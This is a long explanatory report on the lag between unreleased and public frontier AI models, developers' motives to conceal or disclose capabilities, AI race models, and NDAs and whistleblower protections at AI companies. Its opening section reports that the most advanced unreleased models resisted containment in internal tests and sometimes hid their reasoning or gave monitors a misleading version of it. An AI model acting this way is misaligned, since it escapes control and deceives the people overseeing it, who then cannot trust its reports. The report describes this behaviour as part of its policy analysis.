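The most direct evidence of a wide gap came on November 24, in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies told Axios that both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

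Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to deploy future frontier models only internally. The companies could still sell some of the benefits through products for businesses, science and mathematics, though researchers warned that internal use also has risks, according to Business Today. The companies would then never release these models, and the public's knowledge of them would depend on what the companies chose to describe.

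Axios did not name its sources or say how long the models had existed, and the phrase "far more powerful" is imprecise. Some of the sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, so they may have been trying to influence the debate as well as describe it. Still, two dozen is a large number of sources, and outsiders can see evidence for some of what they said. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. These results are strong evidence that unreleased models are ahead of public ones in mathematics, where outsiders can check a finished proof. Outsiders have much less evidence about how well the same models do AI research or resist human control.

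In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed the size of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Neither had stopped releasing models altogether. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2 for professional use on November 17 and began offering one for everyday conversation on November 23, the day before the Axios report. OpenAI had also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

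Buck and Anders were therefore right that the gap could widen again, but so far it seems to have done so mainly because developers can't make their strongest models safe enough to sell. Competition was still pushing developers to release other models quickly. There has been no test yet of whether a company with a secure lead would keep its best model to itself.

### The same lag at a faster pace

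A release lag of constant length hides more when progress speeds up. Suppose a developer releases each model three months after finishing it and says nothing about it before then. The hidden progress is the pace multiplied by the lag:

hidden progress = pace × lag

If AI progress becomes twice as fast, a three-month lag leaves the public as far behind as a six-month lag did at the old pace. The developer would have to cut the lag to six weeks to keep the gap from growing.

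Delaney and Acharya cite figures from the evaluator METR showing that in 2025, GPT-5 had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The length of tasks that models could complete at those odds was doubling roughly every seven months. If the best public model can complete two-hour tasks, a hidden model three months ahead on this trend can complete tasks of 2 × 2^(3/7), or about 2.7, hours. If progress doubles in speed, the doubling time falls to three and a half months, and the hidden model can complete tasks of about 3.6 hours, although the public still waits three months.

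Buck had warned that 2.5 months of foresight would be worth more as progress accelerated. If the pace doubled, those 2.5 months would cover as much progress as five months at the old rate. Doubling is a realistic assumption, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

Developers can narrow the gap without releasing anything sooner by publishing results while a model is still internal. Anthropic issues its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If the company relied on those reports alone, a model that staff began using just after one came out could go unmentioned for up to six months. If the pace of AI progress doubled, outsiders would by then be missing as much progress as a year used to bring.

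## Why developers hide, reveal or exaggerate capabilities

What a developer decides to tell outsiders about an unreleased model depends largely on what it expects to gain or lose.

### The case for expecting concealment

The argument that developers have reason to conceal their best capabilities has four premises: a lead over rivals is valuable; disclosure shortens that lead; disclosure can also bring regulation, theft or public alarm; and most of the harm from secrecy falls on people outside the company. If all four are true, a self-interested developer will tell outsiders less than would be best for everyone. The argument is not evidence that any particular company is hiding something.

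The developer with the best model can charge more for it and use it to speed up its own research. But a hidden lead brings in no revenue, which matters most when rivals are close behind. Hiding a lead is therefore most plausible when a model is worth more as a research tool than as a product. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some idea of how much insiders value such tools. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff.

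Disclosure can shorten a developer's lead even without technical details, since a rival that knows something is possible will try harder to do it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report. But rivals can find out in other ways, since they hire one another's staff and can test any model that is on sale. News of a large lead can even reduce competition, because a competitor that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up. How much disclosure harms the developer therefore depends on what it reveals, since rivals can copy a training method but mostly learn from a test score what level to aim for.

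A company that announces a dangerous capability may invite regulation, theft and public anger. But if it hides the capability and regulators find out, they will probably treat the company more harshly than if it had come forward. Regulation can also benefit a company that already discloses. OpenAI publishes figures on how much AI speeds up its research, and it wants a law requiring all developers to do so. Such a law would require little more of OpenAI than it already does, and would stop its rivals from benefiting from their silence. Theft is a stronger reason for secrecy, though foreign intelligence services probably already know which companies to target.

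The last premise is the hardest to dispute, because a developer doesn't pay for the harm to people who had no chance to prepare. A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, through lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps an order from the government to shut down. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and a large-scale attack could do far more damage than that.

### Evidence from trade-secret rulings

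Researchers have studied other industries to test whether fear of rivals makes companies disclose less. The effect is hard to isolate because companies hide things for several reasons at once. A firm that won't publish separate results for its divisions may be protecting a profitable one from competitors or hiding a weak one from shareholders.

Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, got around this problem by studying a change in US law. Under the "inevitable disclosure doctrine", an employer can get a court order to stop an employee from joining a competitor because the employee would inevitably reveal trade secrets there. State courts adopted the doctrine at different times from the 1970s onward, so the researchers could compare changes at firms in adopting states with changes at firms in states where the law stayed the same. They looked at whether firms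 named their customers, information that matters more to competitors than to investors.

They expected the rulings to make firms more secretive. A competitor that can no longer hire away a firm's staff has to rely more on what the firm publishes, so publishing does the firm more harm. Firms did respond by disclosing less about who their customers were. The data covered more than 28,000 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) between 1994 and 2010, according to Tan, writing in Singapore Management University's research newsletter. The effect was stronger in volatile industries, in industries where new competitors threatened to enter, and among firms that depended less on outside financing.

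Frontier AI is volatile and attracts new competitors, which should make the effect strong, but AI developers also need enormous amounts of outside money, which should weaken it. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, have rejected the doctrine, so engineers there can move to a rival fairly easily. By the reasoning of Li and colleagues, publishing should then do a company less harm, since rivals can learn much of the same information from the people they hire. Hiding a customer's name is also much less serious than hiding a dangerous capability, and the study doesn't show whether companies would treat the two alike.

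A later study of the same rulings, Li and Li's *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward-looking financial information* (2020), covered 1998 to 2011. It found that after a state adopted the doctrine, firms there gave investors earnings forecasts more often and looked further ahead. Li and Li argue that a competitor can do little with a demand forecast if it lacks the trade secrets needed to compete for that demand. The effect was significant among firms with large market shares but not among those with small ones. Together, the two studies suggest that firms decide what to disclose partly according to who will use it.

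### What developers gain by disclosing

AI developers want to impress several audiences. Investors fund progress they have heard about, customers choose the model that looks strongest, and good researchers want to work where the best models are. A reputation for candour also helps, because people have more reason to believe a company's claim that a new model is safe if it has published bad news about its models before.

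Military planners face a similar choice. Some weapons work only if the enemy doesn't know about them, but a secret weapon can't deter anyone. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long studied this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries, using the case of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines. They concluded that states are more likely to reveal a capability that depends on secrecy when it can potentially be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Earlier scholars had mostly thought that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities.

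An AI company that reveals a capability risks having rivals copy it, much as a military that reveals a weapon risks enemy countermeasures. Rivals are good at copying, so the company has reason to be cautious. But secrecy gains it little if rivals will have the same capability within 18 months anyway, as Anthropic expected with Mythos Preview. Unlike a military, a developer should also welcome some countermeasures, such as software makers fixing their products in response to news of a model's hacking ability.

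In a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (*Article Review 145*, 2020) added that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. He also warned that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in battle because its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Similarly, AI developers already publish test results without their training methods, and a model that only insiders have tried may have faults that outsiders would have found quickly.

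### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement that AI companies normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predict text after pretraining, as measured by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI tested the models on its internal code, which it had kept out of their training data, and reported the logarithm of the perplexity.

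GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely options, and the 0.76 model's to about 2.1. Pachocki expects another small drop, to around 0.68 to 0.70, to bring further "transformative capabilities", but admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

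Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but argued that the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more. He wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have met a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI can't negotiate such a limit while keeping its own position secret, so its wish to coordinate gave it a reason to disclose the figures.

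The disclosure was also selective. OpenAI published no training method, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the code is private. OpenAI also chose to publish when the news was good. Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onward. If OpenAI had published the same chart in 2025, investors might have concluded that its pretraining had stalled. They would have been partly wrong, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture. The chart also includes an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2, so outsiders learned something about a model they could not yet use.

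So far there is little evidence that other developers will reciprocate. Microsoft's AI division supported the idea and reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But Microsoft has long been a major investor in OpenAI, so its support is weak evidence of how a hostile competitor would react. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

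### How knowledge of rivals affects a race

Pachocki's plan assumes that developers will find it easier to slow down if they know how far the others have got. An older model of AI races suggests that the same knowledge could make them less careful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

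A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

How careful the teams are depends on what they know:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take risks because they would otherwise have little chance of winning, while strong teams can afford to be careful.
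- **Public information.** Every team knows every team's capability, so the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ.

The formula for public information, s = Δ/e, comes from the second team's choice between overtaking the leader and letting it win. To overtake a leader with safety s and lead Δ, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. These values are equal at s = Δ/e, so the second team stops trying to overtake once the leader's safety is down to that level. If enmity is 1 and the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

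For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When enmity is high, knowing a rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. Under private information, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as μ grows. Under public information, a reckless winner is likely whenever the teams are close in capability. When enmity and μ are both lower, as in the last row, public information is safer. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more knowledge means more danger, which leaves out this exception. They did note that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements.

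In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that being open about safety techniques and goals would probably do good. He was more worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could make the AI race so close that no developer could win if it used a safety method that slowed its work.

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If two countries have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with this probability:

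P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 6, a country ahead by 0.1 has about a 65% chance of winning. In one simulation with high enmity, public information was riskier than private information when m was above 6 and safer when it was below. When m is lower, luck matters more and cutting corners improves a country's chances less, so countries that know they are close have less reason to cut them.

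The researchers illustrated the model with historical cases. The US government sped up its satellite programme after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start a race. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers picked them as illustrations.

Both theoretical models fit AI companies only in part. Developers believe they are in a race, and precautions delay them, as when OpenAI slowed the release of Astra. But AI companies have no single finish line, and a company that comes second with one model can still sell it and try again. Any developer's model can cause an accident, not only the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues examined a version of the race in which the loser's precautions matter too, and found that it was more dangerous. The original assumption of one decisive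 victory would be more realistic if a company gained the secure lead that Buck and Anders imagined.

Neither model includes a regulator, an outside evaluator or a public that might be harmed. "Public information" means only that the competitors know one another's capabilities. The models therefore provide no argument for withholding a dangerous result from a government agency that can keep it confidential. What each side knows is also fixed, so neither model covers decisions to disclose or bluff.

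### Different claims to different audiences

A company can benefit if investors believe its models are more capable than regulators believe they are. Investors pay for capability, while regulators may impose restrictions once capability passes a certain level. The company can give the two groups different impressions without lying, by choosing which results to emphasise.

OpenAI's own figures show how a developer could make its models look stronger or weaker by quoting selectively. In the research report mentioned earlier, OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of work, the agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that serve its models. OpenAI published all three figures, but a salesperson could truthfully quote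 only the 79% and a lobbyist only the 25%.

Executives often talk up models that nobody outside the company can test. In a March 2026 memo, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff to expect a "very strong model" that could "really accelerate the economy", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. The following month, chief scientist Pachocki promised reporters "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reported. Both men had reason to sound optimistic, since OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic in AI agents for business. But by November OpenAI's models were solving famous mathematical problems, so Pachocki had not exaggerated.

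Companies don't always play down danger. OpenAI, for example, announced Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating. The law also limits what listed companies can tell investors.

Exaggeration can backfire by alarming rivals. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force came to believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but they couldn't have done so with so few missiles. An AI company that falsely hints at a huge secret lead could likewise push its competitors to cut corners as they try to catch up.

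### The motives of individuals

Employees of AI developers don't always want what their company wants, but many own shares in it, so they lose money in a scandal and gain when a product succeeds. An employee who reveals a secret may lose a job and friends, while any benefit goes mostly to strangers. Others keep quiet out of loyalty, especially when they trust their managers to deal with any problems.

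Researchers often have a career interest in openness, because they build their reputations on work that other people can see. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) studied the same court rulings as Li, Lin and Zhang and found that stronger protection for employers reduced innovation by individual inventors. The results fit the explanation that inventors who can't easily change jobs have less reason to show other employers how good they are. If so, AI researchers who can easily move to a competitor should be keener to publish than those who can't.

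Some people keep secrets because they are afraid of helping a more dangerous rival. Around 1940, as an atomic bomb began to look achievable, physicists in the United States started withholding their results on nuclear fission, at first largely by voluntary agreement. An AI researcher who thinks a competitor is reckless may likewise stay silent about a discovery, even if announcing it would benefit the researcher's employer. The same concern gives researchers a reason to leak information if they think their own employer is reckless.

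Such fears depend on beliefs about rivals that secrecy makes hard to check. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support research on an atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. He later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

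## Confidentiality contracts and the legal right to speak despite them

An employee who wants to warn the public about a model has usually signed a contract that forbids at least part of what she would say. Suppose she tests a new model, finds that it gives real help with making a nerve agent, and believes her managers ignored the result when they decided to release the model. How much of this she can legally reveal depends on which agreements she signed and whom she tells.

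### What each agreement forbids

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from revealing specified information. Technology companies routinely have staff sign one when they join, and it usually still applies after they leave. Under an NDA, the employee in the example could not describe her test result or the meeting where her managers discussed it, but she could still call the company careless as long as she relied on public facts.

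A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person from criticising the company, even using public facts. A former employee who had signed one could not publish a hostile review of a model's system card, although anyone else could. Companies usually ask for this promise when someone leaves, often in exchange for severance pay.

Some agreements also contain a clause that keeps the agreement itself secret, so the employee can't even explain why she isn't talking.

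| What she signed | Can she describe the ignored test? | Can she criticise the company using public facts? | Can she mention the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | No | Yes | Usually |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Not in a way that makes the company look bad | No | Usually |
| Non-disparagement agreement with a secrecy clause | Not in a way that makes the company look bad | No | No |

Threats to equity make it expensive to refuse or break an agreement, though they add no new prohibition. Start-ups pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which "vest", or become the employee's own, over several years. If a contract allows the company to cancel vested equity, the employee can lose pay she has already earned. A company can do almost as much damage by stopping her from selling. Shares in a private company don't trade on an exchange, so staff often have to wait for a tender offer,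 in which the company arranges for buyers. If the company excludes her from every tender offer, she may be unable to sell shares worth millions of dollars on paper.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though refusing put about $2 million of his equity at risk, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal kept him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from revealing what he had seen there.

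*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made OpenAI's exit agreement public on May 17, 2024. The agreement barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI, and acknowledging that the agreement existed was also a violation. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the clauses, which required signers to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and made anyone who broke the agreement liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

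A contract normally gives each side something, but departing staff who signed OpenAI's agreement got to keep equity they already owned. Vox reported this on May 22 after reviewing hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Under one letter, they had to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", meaning their vested equity. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them, and another asked for two. OpenAI's representatives pushed back on both requests and told the second employee that not signing could affect their equity.

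Most of the former employees gave in. One hired a lawyer and then received a second set of documents, in which OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his equity but said he could not take part in future tender offers if he didn't sign.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised on May 18. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and the leaked copies contained the 60-day condition. The papers also let OpenAI reduce a fired employee's equity to zero and choose who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon had signed a separation letter with the 60-day condition.

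Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. In a 2025 declaration to a federal court, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Markov's accusation should be treated with caution because he was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. But a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he stood to lose money if Musk won.

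On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested equity. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to CNBC. A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees. OpenAI's assurance about tender offers was less firm. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

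Altman was apparently right that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out. It is less clear how many people it kept quiet. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. In a reply to the LessWrong post, she wrote that she had assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that she was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that she could lose her equity.

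Barnes thought that ordinary NDAs and companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism than non-disparagement agreements did. For example, a company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. If she is right, ending non-disparagement agreements does less to help people speak freely than one might expect from the scandal.

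### The search for people still under agreements

After OpenAI released its former staff, outsiders still didn't know who could speak freely. The LessWrong post listed some of the people who had left and estimated that more than 500 might have signed. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them. Several people on the list worked on AI policy or safety testing, including at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes.

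The post proposed a version of the "warrant canary". Some companies state on their websites that the government has never secretly demanded their customers' data, and delete the statement if they receive such a demand. Under the proposal, former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make other people's silence more informative.

The estimate of 500 is a count of people who could have signed, and several people on the original list replied that they never had. Others had reason to stay silent, because the secrecy clause might still forbid any mention of the ban on criticism even after OpenAI had ended it. One former employee realised this after receiving an email that ended the ban, and OpenAI gave permission to mention it when asked. OpenAI's emails also differed. In some, it said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while in at least one it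 lifted only the bans on disparagement and on recruiting its staff.

Former employees also disagreed about what they had signed. The LessWrong post interpreted one clause as banning any action that might hurt OpenAI's finances, which would make it hard for a signer to work as a regulator. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause only prevented people from taking OpenAI's business relationships with them. The writers admitted that he might be right.

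### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic used similar agreements on a smaller scale. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left in mid-2022 after six months, wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he signed one in return for cash. He had no equity that the company could threaten to take away, and he described nothing improper about the payment, but he later felt that he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

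In mid-2024, a critic wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had paid at least one person to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. One of Anthropic's cofounders replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. The cofounder said its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms by default, as had some contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing these terms since June 1, the cofounder added, and anyone who had signed them could now say so. The company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

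The cofounder also called some of the old agreements "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee disputed this, saying his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. The cofounder then said that Anthropic was not denying it had offered confidential agreements. After Nanda asked, Anthropic released him from both the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause.

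Employees leaving Anthropic could refuse such an agreement without losing anything they had already earned, and at least one who left in 2023 said the company had never offered him one. The pressure to sign was therefore much weaker than at OpenAI. At both companies, though, the secrecy clauses kept outsiders from knowing which former employees had accepted money for their silence.

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows non-disparagement clauses only if they leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clauses exist. This protection is weaker than a law because the company can change the policy by publishing a new version.

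### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

The signers asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way for staff to contact the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted a culture in which staff could criticise openly, as long as they protected trade secrets. If the other routes failed, they wanted companies not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks. Under these terms, the employee with the nerve-agent result would have to try the private routes before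 going to a newspaper.

Raising a concern internally can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he wrote a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and shared it with the board after a major incident. OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later fired him for leaking, though he said the document in question contained nothing confidential. Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

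In July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, to investigate OpenAI's contracts. The complaint concerned reports to the government, which OpenAI had not specifically addressed when it released former staff from contractual obligations in May. According to The Washington Post, the lawyer's letter alleged that OpenAI made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower payments and get the company's consent before disclosing information to regulators. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported that SEC rules forbid companies to impede such communications.

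US Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in an August letter to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts and a record of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of public news about the complaint doesn't show that the agency rejected it.

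### What happens when the law weakens NDAs

Nobody has measured how much information NDAs suppress at AI companies. The best evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. Most private employers in the United States now also use NDAs, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*.

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studies laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois, effective from 2019 onward, that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. It compares workers' reviews of their employers on the website Glassdoor before and after the laws changed, using other states as a comparison group. If ratings would otherwise have followed the same trend in all the states, any extra change in the three states was due to the laws.

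The laws lowered firms' average ratings by about 5%, which would be a little under 0.2 stars for a firm rated 3.5 out of five. Workers also filed more complaints with federal agencies. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) reports figures from an earlier draft that better show what workers had been holding back. One-star reviews rose by 16%, and reviewers mentioned harassment 22% more often. Evan Starr was involved in both publications, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

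In their 2026 PNAS study, Sockin and colleagues argue that the silence also harms people who never signed a confidentiality contract, because job seekers can't tell which employers to avoid and good employers find it harder to stand out. The argument also applies to AI, where a careful developer gets less credit for its caution if employees of careless ones can't talk.

The effect may not be the same size for disclosures about AI. The same laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the 5% can't all be attributed to weaker NDAs. Publicity about workplace harassment may also have encouraged people to speak. Glassdoor reviewers are volunteers and can post anonymously, whereas someone who reveals a secret about a frontier model may be one of only ten people who knew it. Harassment is illegal, and the state laws didn't protect workers who wanted to reveal lawful conduct.

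A second study, *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025), found that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, affected firms appeared in the news more often and the articles became more negative. Share prices also reacted more strongly to these articles, which suggests that investors were learning something new. The increase in coverage was concentrated in firms with many employees and a lot of media attention. AI developers get a lot of media attention, but they employ far fewer people than the largest American companies.

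Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026) found in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* that such laws reduced the hiring of women at venture-backed start-ups by about 8%. The firms probably saw a greater legal risk in hiring people who might one day report harassment. The same firms also promoted more women and lost more male managers. An AI developer might react similarly to stronger whistleblower rights, by avoiding applicants who seem likely to use them.

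### Legal protection for people who speak

Several laws override confidentiality contracts, but each protects only certain reports to certain people.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit, but not posts on social media. It applies to trade-secret claims, and its text doesn't include claims for breach of contract. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality contracts can't claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

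SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any action that impedes a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including threatening to enforce an NDA. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's critics accused it of the same practice.

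California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting violations of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

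SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk while fixing a server may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers all employees but protects them only when they report a suspected violation of law.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. A contract can't waive its protections. Unlike the American laws described here, the directive sometimes protects a person who goes public, for example if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases) or there is an imminent danger to the public. It will mostly help people who work in Europe, so a researcher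 in San Francisco probably can't count on it.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. It would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees and contractors could report to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and no employment contract could remove these rights. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) notes that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is sponsoring a companion bill in the House of Representatives.

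The bill has support from both parties, and 22 groups signed a letter in favour of it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But it was still pending in November 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

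### A capability that breaks no law

These laws work best when a company has done something illegal, but many capabilities that would alarm the public are legal to develop and keep secret.

| Law | Must the person suspect a violation of law? | Protection for going to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes | No |
| SEC rule | Yes, of securities law | No |
| SB 53 | No, if there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | No |
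| EU directive | Yes, of EU law | In limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No, if the company fails to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No |

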